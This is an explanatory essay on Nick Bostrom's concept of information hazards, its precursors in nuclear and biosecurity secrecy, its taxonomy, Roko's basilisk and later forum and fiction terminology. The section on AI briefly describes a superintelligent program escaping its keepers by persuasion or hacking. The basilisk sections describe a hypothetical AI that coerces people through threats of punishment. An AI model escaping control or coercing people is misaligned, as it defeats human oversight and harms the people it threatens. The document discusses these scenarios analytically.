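# Infohazards: how the idea spread into AI and biosecurity, and whether it encouraged too much secrecy

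## What an information hazard is, and where the term came from

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea while he was at Oxford University. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

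The definition covers trivial harms as well as catastrophic ones. When Bostrom's father missed an important football match because of work, he would sometimes avoid the news all day so that he could watch the repeat. Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, could never resist dropping hints. The risk that he would give away the score was an information hazard. Publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal virus also creates an information hazard, because someone with the right equipment might use the sequence to rebuild the virus. Bostrom pointed out that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already public, and that machines for synthesising DNA were getting better and easier to obtain.

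Bostrom's definition covers only true information. He left out cases such as a company telling patients that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because everyone already understands how falsehoods do damage. Falsehoods can also be corrected, but correction is no help when the harmful information is accurate, as a genome may be. He excluded orders, such as a dictator shouting "Invade that country!", because the harm comes from the command rather than from anything listeners learn from it. He would not ordinarily call it a risk when someone may suffer deserved harm, such as a criminal whose hiding place the police discover, though he allowed that the criminal would. Whether something counts as an information hazard therefore depends a little on whose interests one considers.

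Readers also tend to overlook the word "risk". Calling information hazardous means that its spread could cause harm, but leaves open how likely or severe the harm is and what good the information would do. Bostrom said he was not trying to settle how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. His advice is milder than the term's reputation would suggest: "In many cases, the best response is no response". He thought the benefits of information may be so large that society invests too little in it even after counting every hazard, and that ignorance is often more dangerous. Where some response is needed, secrecy is only one option. People can also put less effort into looking for certain facts, or present them in a safer format. Sometimes the harm comes from partial information, and the solution is to publish more.

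He ended the paper without choosing between a more selective attitude to research and a firm commitment to free inquiry. He even suggested that the best argument for uncompromising openness might rest on an information hazard, since news of convenient exceptions could weaken the norm of truthful reporting. The paper contains no general instruction to keep quiet.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on threats to humanity's survival, pointed out in a February 2020 explainer that because an information hazard is a "risk", a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be one even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group recommended the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody can point to a specific reason to expect harm, and it advised against applying the label to all of biology. One reader replied that he had been wondering about this, since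 the concept would be nearly vacuous if it covered all basic research. That worry is fair, because almost any finding might eventually help somebody do something terrible. The term is therefore useful only when its user can say roughly who might do what with the information.

In everyday use, people also apply the word to the information itself, as in "that genome is an infohazard". The forum LessWrong now defines the term as "some true information that could harm people" and quotes Bostrom's own definition further down the page, while the EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry keeps to a risk arising from the spread of true information. The looser usage is mostly harmless, but it makes it a little easier to think of information as something to lock away, rather than to weigh the risk of spreading it against other things.

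### The people and institutions around the idea

Bostrom wrote the paper at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group he founded at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. In his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving researchers, recalls only three salaried research staff besides the director in the early years. He writes that the institute would regularly pick up a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, gather a field around it and then hand it over to others. Its staff deliberately took their ideas to policymakers, entrepreneurs and particular research communities as well as to other academics. Sandberg admits some bias, but the practice he describes helps to explain how a classification in a philosophy journal could reach virologists and AI companies.

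The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. The institute said that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute's closing statement lists information hazards among the ideas it helped originate.

The institute's ideas reached a much wider readership through Overcoming Bias, a group blog it helped start in November 2006. Sandberg calls the blog a seed of LessWrong, the forum that AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. LessWrong is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose group of people who try to find and correct errors in their own reasoning. Many of them also believe that advanced AI could end human life.

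Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, overlaps heavily with that community. Some give to global health charities, while others concentrate on existential risks, meaning events that would wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. Open Philanthropy, backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has been the largest funder of work on existential risks. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It had given the Future of Humanity Institute more than $20 million by July 2022, according to the institute's entry on the EA Forum, and it also funded a good deal of biosecurity and AI safety research elsewhere.

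Bostrom argued that existential risks can deserve substantial concern even if they are unlikely and remote, because the stakes are so extreme. Someone who accepts that argument may see reason to withhold a finding even if there is only a small chance that it would help cause a global disaster, while someone who doubts it would need a much higher chance to be persuaded. Much of the later dispute over secrecy stems from this disagreement. The overlap among authors, forum readers and grant recipients also makes the term's own influence harder to judge, since people who shared a worry before 2009 would probably have kept acting on it even if nobody had coined the term.

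### Withholding before there was a word for it

They would have had plenty of precedent. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worked out that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and later assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Bostrom cites Szilard as evidence that physicists could have seen the danger in their work at least that early.

After German chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938, Szilard began asking colleagues to hold back their results because he feared Nazi Germany would build a bomb. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was measuring how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Enrico Fermi and others in the United States agreed, some of them reluctantly, to delay publication. Joliot-Curie's group published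 anyway that spring, and the agreement collapsed. A second attempt was more successful. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication.

That arrangement also risked drawing attention to the research it was meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American researchers on fission had stopped publishing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme. Bostrom's paper makes the general point that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Nearly every later case involves the same two difficulties as the fission episode. One party can disclose what everyone else is withholding, and the silence itself can reveal that there is something to hide.

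After the war the American government turned this improvised practice into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on the design of the hydrogen bomb. Morland had worked without access to classified documents. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. In 2017 a user of the forum LessWrong posted an excerpt from the case. The excerpt is now in the *Information Hazards* collection on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

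Biologists had a similar argument after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004 the US National Academies published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. It dealt with dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for good or harm. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review beforehand, including attempts to make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more virulent. It left much of the judgement to scientists and proposed a national advisory board, which the government set up the same year. The report came out five years before Bostrom's draft and didn't use his terms.

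### What the term added, and how it spread

Bostrom's paper begins with cases where people already accept that ignorance is useful: courts keep evidence from juries, drug researchers don't tell trial patients which treatment they are getting, journals conceal reviewers' names, and firms guard trade secrets. Each field had its own rules and terms for these cases. Bostrom thought that some of the harms knowledge can cause were "unduly neglected", and he wanted a common vocabulary for discussing them.

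A common name helps people carry lessons from one field to another. A biologist who has read about Flerov, for example, may think twice about abruptly stopping a line of publications. Bostrom's distinctions among the types of hazard also help, because a general idea may be dangerous in a different way from a detailed recipe. But one word now covers both a football score and a thermonuclear blueprint, and a listener can't tell from the word alone which sort of case the speaker has in mind. Convergence Analysis observed that people mostly use it for large technological and existential risks, so applying it to a doubtful case may make that case sound more serious than is warranted.

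The main dates are these:

- **2009.** Bostrom (2009), in *Information Hazards*, a draft of the later paper, already used the definition in its final wording. LessWrong and the EA Forum both date the term to 2011, which is the year of the journal article.
- **2011.** The *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* published the finished paper.
- **June 2012.** A user called Alex_Altair created LessWrong's wiki page on the concept, as the revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards* (2012) page shows. The Alignment Forum is a sister site that shares the wiki.
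- **2018 to 2019.** The idea entered biosecurity journals. The biologist Kevin Esvelt put the term in the title of an article in *PLOS Pathogens* in October 2018, and Gregory Lewis and colleagues followed with *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* in 2019. In AI, OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would hold back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 over concerns about misuse.
- **May 2024.** OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, with a rule against providing information hazards.

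Even on LessWrong, the idea took years to catch on. When a user posted a bare link to the paper under the title *Information Hazards*, readers voted the post down as too thin for the main page. Of the 58 posts in GreaterWrong's collection, six date from before 2018 and 49 from 2020 or later. Users can add the label to old posts but may not have done so, so the count is a rough guide at best, though it fits the rest of the chronology. Some writers began to use "infohazard" mainly for information that harms the person who learns it. Others proposed "cognitohazard" for that case and "exfohazard" for information that endangers people only once others learn it.

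Tracing the idea's influence requires distinguishing people who use the word from those who cite Bostrom's paper. The Model Spec uses the word, as does the AI company Conjecture, which posted its internal "infohazard policy" on LessWrong in 2022. Such uses show that the term had spread, but a writer may have picked it up from a forum or from fiction and may mean something Bostrom did not. Lewis and his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute cited the paper itself. A citation is better evidence that an author encountered Bostrom's argument, including its cautions against suppression, although authors also cite papers without engaging with their arguments.

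A third group withholds something for similar reasons but mentions neither the word nor the paper. Szilard, Breit and the Fink committee belong here because they came before the paper. When a laboratory today withholds a result and says it fears misuse, Bostrom may have influenced the decision, or the staff may have reached it independently, as physicists did in 1939. Attributing the secrecy to his idea requires further evidence, such as a document that uses his categories or a participant who recalls having them in mind.

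## Bostrom's classification of harms from true information

In the 2011 paper, Bostrom sorted information hazards by how the information travels and by the harm it leads to. He listed six ways it can travel, which he called modes of transfer, and 27 types of harm, arranged in six groups. One piece of information can belong to several categories in each list.

### How the information travels

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of a fission bomb may be all the guidance a capable physicist needs, because she can work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, since once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows that it can be done.

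An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, even if it is already public. Bostrom explained that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker who wants to do a lot of it has to search for a good one. A government that talks constantly about viral attacks shortens that search by implying that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. This also means that the better defenders get at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

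So pointing out that information is already public doesn't fully answer a worry about publishing it. It is still a fairly good answer in many cases, because almost any discussion of a danger draws some attention to it, and calling something an attention hazard doesn't show how much difference the extra attention makes. Bostrom applied the point to his own field, acknowledging that thinking about existential risks could do more harm than good because people who have a good idea will be tempted to share it. He preferred to believe that such work reduces the risks on balance, but he gave no evidence for that.

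He thought people were especially likely to overlook attention, template, signaling and evocation hazards. A template hazard arises when people copy an example, often without noticing. A firm may imitate the way its rival is organised, and a child may pick up a bad role model's habits. A signaling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who does it. For instance, serious scholars may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because studying it could damage their reputations. If most stay away, society loses the research. Those who do study it may protect themselves by adding needless mathematics that cranks would find hard to imitate. An evocation hazard comes from how something is described, since a vivid description can stir up reactions that a dry account of the same event would not.

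### What harm it does

The six groups of harms differ mainly in whether anyone intends the harm and in what gets damaged.

Adversarial risks arise when information strengthens an enemy or competitor, or weakens our position against one. Bostrom's main example is military research. A country that invents a weapon also creates information that its enemies can steal or copy, so it may end up facing its own inventions in war. If secrecy can keep a leading power only about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals, faster research doesn't widen its lead and only moves both sides more quickly towards weapons that make war more destructive. A country in that position might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The remedy in this case is to delay producing the information rather than produce it and hide it.

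True information can disrupt social organisation and markets even when nobody exploits it and everyone uses it sensibly. Bostrom imagines hundreds of fans driving to the Glastonbury music festival who reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a hazy memory of the way that is correct two times in three. The first two cars turn right. The third driver remembers the way as left, but he thinks he is more likely to be wrong than both of them are, so he follows, and so does everyone behind him. There is a one in nine chance that the first two drivers both choose wrongly, in which case the whole crowd gets lost and the organisers cancel the festival. If thick fog hid the cars in front, each driver would rely on memory, about two thirds would arrive, and the festival would go ahead.

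Bostrom's group of risks of irrationality and error covers true information that misleads people because their minds work imperfectly. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people before asking them to estimate a figure about African countries. People who saw a higher number tended to give a higher estimate, although they could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

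Information can also damage valuable states and activities. For example, a dying woman's only son has been killed in a distant war, and a letter with the news is on its way. She will spend her last days in despair if it arrives quickly, but die in peace if it is late. Bostrom distinguished the pain of the news from whether knowing it is bad for her overall. On some theories of well-being, a person's life goes worse if she is ignorant of what matters most to her, however content she feels, so the letter could harm the woman in one respect and benefit her in another.

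Information technology systems can cause harm by malfunctioning or by working exactly as designed. A government might build a database of its citizens for good purposes, and a later government might use it to find dissidents. Bostrom kept this category fairly narrow. Breaking a laptop by dropping it destroys a useful source of information, but it isn't an information hazard because the harm doesn't come from information spreading.

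A development hazard arises when progress in some field gives people new powers that can do damage, whether or not a rivalry already exists. Many of the physicists who laid the foundations of the atomic bomb had entered the field for the pleasure of discovery. Bostrom thought they could perhaps be excused for assuming that nothing very bad would come of their work. He judged his own generation more harshly because it knows that such work led to the bomb.

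### A virus genome and a film ending

The genome sequence of the 1918 influenza virus is a data hazard. If scientists also report that they have rebuilt a working virus from it, they create an idea hazard, because readers learn that it can be done. A press release that calls the virus one of the deadliest ever studied may add an attention hazard. An editor who cuts the sequence from a paper addresses the data hazard, but leaves the idea hazard in place and may draw more attention to the virus.

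The harm is an enemy hazard if the worry is that a particular hostile state will use the sequence in a weapons programme. It is a development hazard if the worry is that the technology lends itself to abuse by all sorts of people, or makes a severe accident likely. Bostrom admitted that the line between them is "somewhat vague" and that one technology can pose both. The distinction still matters in practice because a government worried about one rival can share the sequence with its allies and keep it from that rival, but it has no such list of people to exclude if it is worried about anyone with a DNA synthesis machine.

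A revealed film ending belongs to the same scheme:

| | Published virus genome | Film ending revealed early |
|---|---|---|
| Mode of transfer | Data, perhaps with idea and attention | Data |
| Type of harm | Enemy hazard or development hazard | Spoiler hazard, a kind of psychological reaction hazard |
| Who suffers | Possibly millions of people who never saw the sequence | The person who hears the ending |
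| What else it takes to cause harm | Skill, equipment, and malice or an accident | Nothing |
| How the people at risk can protect themselves | Hardly at all | By avoiding reviews and plot summaries |

Bostrom's classification does not account for how likely a harm is. A film spoiler will almost certainly do a small harm to someone who cares about the film. Most published genomes will probably never help anyone start an epidemic, although the damage would be enormous if one did. Someone deciding what to publish would want to know both the likelihood and the severity of the harm, but the labels "data hazard" and "development hazard" don't indicate either.

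### Where AI fits

Bostrom's table is misleading about AI. It lists "artificial intelligence hazard" as a subtype of information system hazard, alongside failures and misuse of computer networks, but the text of the paper mostly excludes it.

Bostrom defined an artificial intelligence hazard as a threat that comes mainly from a program's intelligence rather than from any machinery it controls at the start. A superintelligent program that could only exchange text with its human keepers might still talk or hack its way out, and then persuade people to act for it. In a robot hazard, such as an autonomous vehicle that can launch missiles on its own initiative, the danger comes mainly from the physical equipment. Bostrom said that neither would ordinarily count as an information system hazard. A computer virus that infected an AI's operating system would count, because the harm comes from an informational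 input. Since a human brain is also an information system in some sense, the category could be stretched to cover every danger from intelligence, but Bostrom saw little point in making it that broad.

AI appears again under development hazards, as do nanotechnology and biotechnology. Researchers' discoveries let people build more powerful systems, which may do harm. Bostrom noted that AI research may also draw on neuroscience, statistics and semiconductor physics, so the contributing knowledge is spread over many fields.

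On this reading, the information hazard is the risk from spreading knowledge of how to build a dangerous system, which is separate from the risk of what the finished system does of its own accord. A laboratory that withholds a training method is responding to an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, while one that tries to stop its model from escaping is mostly addressing the other risk. Readers who know only Bostrom's table can easily miss this distinction. LessWrong's wiki page reproduces the table and uses artificial intelligence hazard as its sample definition, an odd choice given how carefully Bostrom set that category apart.

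### Bostrom's cautions about secrecy

Bostrom left others to measure and weigh the harms, though he said that nobody could reach a considered view on policy without doing so. He used most of his examples to clarify concepts, and explained in a footnote to his account of the used-car market that he wasn't trying to describe any real phenomenon in detail. One exception is a study that found evidence that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the bank began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. That is a real drawback of openness, but the study doesn't show how often such drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

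Bostrom thought the best response was often to do nothing, and he also had several reasons to distrust secrecy as a remedy. One was that it can backfire. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright that Bostrom found rather dull, the book became a bestseller. He blamed "clumsy" attempts at suppression, so discreet ones might still work, but people can't always know beforehand how discreet their attempt will be.

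Bostrom also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people inside a secretive institution gain status from access to secrets and so tend to see publication as dangerous. Bostrom wrote that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on protection from scrutiny. A particular claim of danger may still be true, but the word of the people who hold the secret isn't enough to establish it.

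A third reason comes from the classification itself, which includes norm hazards, where information upsets expectations on which a useful social norm depends. In a society with little corruption, people do well by being honest, but someone who learns that most of her colleagues take bribes has less reason to refuse them, so even true news about corruption can make it worse. Science depends on a similar expectation, that researchers will report what they find. Researchers who learn that their colleagues drop results whenever it suits them have less reason to trust the published record or to report their own awkward findings. Bostrom raised this argument for uncompromising openness at the end of the paper.

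The argument is strongest against convenient exceptions, which were his main concern. A rare exception under a public rule would probably do less damage, because scientists would know what was missing from the record and roughly why. Private decisions to say nothing are harder to defend on this ground, because outsiders cannot tell how many there have been.

Other remedies change the conditions that make information harmful, without restricting the information itself. Suppose genetic tests tell people their risk of disease, but the law stops insurers from seeing the results. People at high risk buy more insurance, insurers raise their prices, healthier people drop out, and in an extreme case the market collapses. Publicly funded health care for everyone would remove that danger without hiding test results. A vaccine might be a comparable measure against a dangerous pathogen, and researchers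 may need to share information to make one.

Bostrom left two positions open in his conclusion. The more selective one would have outsiders help decide which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or perhaps impede, because scholars are likely to be biased in favour of their own fields. Democratic preferences might also have more influence over research. Defenders of free inquiry could hope instead that new technology will put everyone under constant surveillance, including those doing the watching, and so prevent the worst misuses.

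Bostrom worries that researchers tend to overrate the value of their own research and that officials who work with secrets tend to overrate the danger of releasing them, so neither group should be the only judge of what to release.

### The 2009 draft and the promised companion paper

The paper changed little between the 2009 draft and its publication two years later. Bostrom dropped the draft's opening line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow", moved the summary table from the closing discussion to an earlier page, and altered some wording. The definitions, types of hazard and main arguments, including the cautions about secrecy, stayed the same, so the gap matters only for dating the idea.

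In a footnote to both versions, Bostrom says he hopes to take up some of the policy questions in a companion paper. He doesn't seem to have published one under that description, but he later did the kind of weighing he had put off in 2011 for one technology, AI. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examines whether it would be good for the world if developers were open about such things as their source code, data, safety techniques and goals. Bostrom judged the short-term effects of more openness mostly beneficial and the longer-term effects complicated. His answer depended partly on whether one wants to benefit people alive now or to count future generations equally.

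In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what would happen if an invention made mass destruction easy. He imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery, and asked what Leo Szilard could have done after discovering this. Szilard would persuade few colleagues to stop publishing unless he explained his reasons, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, students and professors would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Even if nobody in the United States talked, scientists abroad would eventually make the same discovery.

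Bostrom concluded that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure", but he also wrote that complete scientific openness may not always be best. He suggested limiting access to some of the most advanced instruments and information in biotechnology. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own machines. He wanted protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones where possible, and he argued that a general solution would require far more effective surveillance and global governance. He said almost nothing about the drawbacks of those measures, though he acknowledged that a full judgement would have to include them. Over the decade he became more specific about catastrophe and more willing to discuss drastic controls, but he still doubted that people could keep a dangerous discovery secret for long.

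### A vocabulary without a decision rule

The scheme is most useful for making a vague worry more precise. For example, someone might call a paper's methods section a data hazard and say that the likely harm is an enemy hazard involving one particular state. Others can then check whether that state already has the data and whether removing the section would make any difference.

The classification is much less useful for deciding what to do. Its categories overlap, and Bostrom marked embarrassment hazards as "mixed" because they combine several kinds of harm. The categories are also extremely broad. He wrote that medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality can pose development hazards, because a larger population might put pressure on the environment or lead to conflict. He added that a development can carry some risk without being bad on balance. Fitting one of the categories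 is therefore not enough reason by itself to withhold information.

A catalogue of harms from information is also inherently one-sided. If a company hides the results of a drug trial and patients die because their doctors never saw them, the deaths don't come from an information hazard, since no information spread. Anyone who works through the 27 types will find possible reasons against publishing, along with a few reasons for it, such as the norm hazard that secrecy creates. The ordinary benefits of publishing aren't listed. Bostrom discussed them at the end of the paper, but a reader who remembers only the table will miss them. A fairly neutral classification could have encouraged too much caution in this way, though whether it did depends on how readers used it.

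Bostrom had said he was offering a vocabulary, so it is hardly a fault that he left others to add a threshold of danger, a method for estimating probabilities and a rule for deciding. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* explained his data, idea and attention hazards but left the question of when and how to reduce a hazard to a separate post.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) quoted Bostrom's definition in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They also proposed asking how much a finding adds to what is already widely available, and how much it would help people with good intentions as well as those with bad ones. If doing harm requires several pieces of knowledge, they considered it most dangerous to release the piece that is hardest to discover.

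Two of their cases show why these additions matter. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence, because existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise it. In 2001 an Australian group reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus enabled it to kill vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. In Bostrom's terms the toxin sequence is a data hazard, the mousepox result is closer to an idea hazard, and either could be an enemy or development hazard. Those labels give no reason to treat the two cases differently, but Lewis and colleagues did. They thought the toxin could at worst become a weapon of terror, since even states had struggled to spread toxins widely enough to kill very large numbers, and they leaned towards at least limited disclosure. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation,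 so they wanted a stronger justification for publishing the mousepox work.

They also advised that uncertainty about how hazardous a finding is should usually make people more cautious, because underestimating a danger can do far more harm than overestimating it. This rule is defensible, but it is theirs rather than Bostrom's, and it favours withholding more than his remark that the best response is often to do nothing. Two people could agree on how to classify an unclear result under his scheme and still disagree about whether to publish it.

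## How online forums and fiction changed the meaning of the word

Bostrom used the term to mean a risk from true information, whoever might be harmed. Over the following decade, people on internet forums also began to use it for the dangerous information itself, for information that harms whoever learns it, for disturbing ideas that may not be true, and in jokes about sweets. The original sense survived alongside these, so two people can agree that something is an infohazard and mean different things.

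### From a risk to a thing

LessWrong's wiki entry on information hazards began in 2012 with Bostrom's definition, which described them as a kind of risk. The Alignment Forum's revision history shows that on 16 April 2020 an editor, Ruby, replaced it with a short introduction that defined an information hazard as "some information which could harm people if known". The new wording no longer required the information to be true. Ruby's two examples were a formula for making cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes people great mental harm. Ruby also told users that the page was for discussing the phenomenon and "Not for actual Information Hazards themselves", which implies that a hazard is something a user could post. That October Ruby restored the word "true" and put Bostrom's definition back, lower down the page.

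Ruby was probably recording how people already used the word. In 2014 Yudkowsky had called a family of ideas "pure infohazards" while explaining why he had deleted a post and banned its subject from LessWrong.

### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known about existential risks but had not given all they could to reduce them. The AI could do more good if it existed sooner, so it would want people in the past to expect this punishment and work harder. Roko argued that people who had thought about the threat would be the most likely targets, because only they could respond to it. Reading his post therefore seemed to put the reader in danger.

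For the argument to work, a future threat must be able to affect people in the past, and Roko took a mechanism for this from Yudkowsky's work on the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory of rational choice under which two players can cooperate without communicating if each knows the other reasons the same way. Roko thought the same reasoning could work between agents at different times, and for threats as well as promises. He meant the argument as an objection to the kind of AI Yudkowsky then hoped to build, but critics have often described it as a pitch for donations.

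Other users mostly rejected the argument at the time. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, which the forum published after the ban ended, explains why. Once the AI exists, punishing people for what they did earlier uses up resources and changes nothing. Under Yudkowsky's theory, the AI would have a reason to carry out the threat only if its victims could tell from its reasoning whether it was bluffing. Nobody knows enough about a future AI's reasoning to do that, so the AI would do better to let people believe the threat and then not punish them. A person can also adopt a firm policy of never giving in to blackmail, which removes the reason to threaten them.

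Yudkowsky replied to Roko with "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", followed by two sentences in capital letters. He wrote that thinking about such blackmailers in enough detail was the only thing that could give them a motive. He said he was banning the post partly for that reason and partly because it might give people nightmares. Roko had reported that someone at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, was already having them.

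RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, preserves the deletion notice in its article *Roko's basilisk*. In the notice, Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false. So by July 2010 he was already treating an idea as dangerous to the person who learned it, whether or not it was true. Under Bostrom's definition, a false argument isn't an information hazard, though a corrected version that worked would be.

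### When people began calling it an information hazard

Yudkowsky called Roko's idea "a genuinely dangerous thought". Neither his comment nor his deletion notice contains the word "hazard", although Bostrom had circulated his draft in 2009. For some months people mostly wrote about "the forbidden post" or "the basilisk", and a user called cousin_it first wrote "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, according to RationalWiki's article.

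One participant who was especially well placed to use Bostrom's term did not use it when asked about the deletion later in 2010. This researcher had worked on the underlying decision theory at the Future of Humanity Institute and had discussed it with Roko while they shared lodgings in Oxford. The researcher called Yudkowsky's intent benign and the deletion a mistake, and thought the information probably had a negative expected value for most people exposed to it.

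The label came after the ban began. At some point during the ban, LessWrong adopted a deletion policy that mentioned information hazards, but a user complained that it didn't seem to cover the basilisk because it expressly excluded mental-health reasons. In August 2014, Yudkowsky used the word on Reddit to describe Roko's post. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Bostrom's paper caused the ban. It more strongly suggests that people later found his vocabulary useful for justifying it.

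In the 2014 explanation, Yudkowsky said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had never believed the scenario, but had worried that some unknown variant might work. Since none of the variants could benefit anyone, he saw no reason to expose people to them, no matter how likely they were to be true. He added that experts should never discuss such ideas, even to explain why one fails, in case somebody finds a way to fix it.

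Yudkowsky was recalling the affair four years later, and it had embarrassed him. His account fits fairly well with his original comment, in which he already doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk. His claim that there was no benefit to set against the danger is less convincing. Reading the argument may have done nobody any good, but people who had already read it and were frightened could have benefited from seeing it refuted. In December 2010 one user pointed out that a reader who respected Yudkowsky would be more scared to hear him call the idea a basilisk than to hear him call it nonsense. If nobody is allowed to explain why an idea fails, readers can't easily tell a false alarm from a real danger.

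### How the ban spread the story

The ban lasted about five years. One user protested in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, threatening to increase existential risk by 0.0001% every time Yudkowsky censored a post. According to RationalWiki, the user planned to do this by sending right-wing bloggers emails that might encourage harmful regulation. The threat was itself blackmail, which was also the subject of the deleted post, and Yudkowsky did not give in.

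A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor took the ban as proof that the forum's members believed Roko. The ban made it hard for members to reply on their own forum, so RationalWiki remained the main source for several years. The nightmares Roko had mentioned are probably the source of a rumour, repeated in an Observer article, that a reader had had a nervous breakdown. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

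Some people seem to have been upset. Roko left the forum and later wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas". But Gwern, a prominent LessWrong user, thought that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who believed in it, even when they were talking to people who did not.

Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake", which seems right, but the wider lesson about secrecy is less clear. LessWrong advises people who know of a real infohazard to be careful about suppressing it visibly, though it also warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident. When the forum reopened the subject in October 2015, a reader pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works. The reader claimed, for example, that moderators of Reddit's technology forum had used a program to remove every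 post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. The basilisk affair shows what can happen when a forum's founder angrily deletes a post in public, but it is poor evidence of what happens when researchers quietly decide not to publish.

### Basilisks, memetic hazards and cognitohazards in fiction

The name "basilisk" comes from a legendary reptile that could kill with a glance, by way of the science fiction writer David Langford. In his 1988 story "BLIT", a man paints a wall with an image that kills people who look at it. A commenter on Roko's post noticed its resemblance to the story.

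Yudkowsky defended himself by citing the story, in which villains paint basilisks on walls and good characters try to erase them. He thought a decent moderator should erase them too. But Langford's image kills its victims before they can examine it, and nobody gains anything by seeing it. Readers of Roko's argument could look for its mistakes, and most who did found some. The comparison works only if the idea would harm people who understand it as well as people misled by it.

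The SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project on the web, added more terms. Its contributors write mock case files for a secret organisation that captures dangerous anomalies and hides them from the public. They use "cognitohazard" for something that harms a person who perceives or thinks about it. "Memetic hazard", which probably began there too, builds on the older sense of "meme", an idea or habit that spreads from person to person. Some people use "memetic hazard" for any information that harms the knower, while others use it only for a harmful idea that also makes its victims want to pass it on.

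In these stories secrecy is usually the sensible response, because the hazard harms people as soon as they encounter it and has few good uses. Someone who learned the vocabulary from them might plausibly expect the same of real cases, but the words may also have caught on simply because they sound exciting. One LessWrong user shared a hostile article about the forum under the title *Another LessWrongers are crazy article* and opened the post with "WARNING: Memetic hazard." It is hard to tell how seriously the user meant it.

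### The argument over names in 2020

In early 2020 a LessWrong user called eukaryote tried to clear up confusion over the word "infohazard". Some of eukaryote's acquaintances used it as Bostrom did, for instance about the dangers of publishing certain biological methods. Others used it only for information that may harm the person who knows it. The plans for a nuclear weapon are hazardous in Bostrom's sense, but they don't normally hurt the engineer who reads them. eukaryote wanted to keep "infohazard" for Bostrom's broader sense and at first proposed "memetic hazard" for information that may harm the person who knows it.

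MichaelA, who wrote for Convergence Analysis, objected to the term "memetic hazard" because it sounded to him broader than "information hazard", since memes may be true or false and may harm anyone. Convergence was also about to use the term for harms from ideas that change as they spread, or that win out because they are catchy. eukaryote promptly switched to "cognitohazard", a term openly borrowed from the SCP Foundation.

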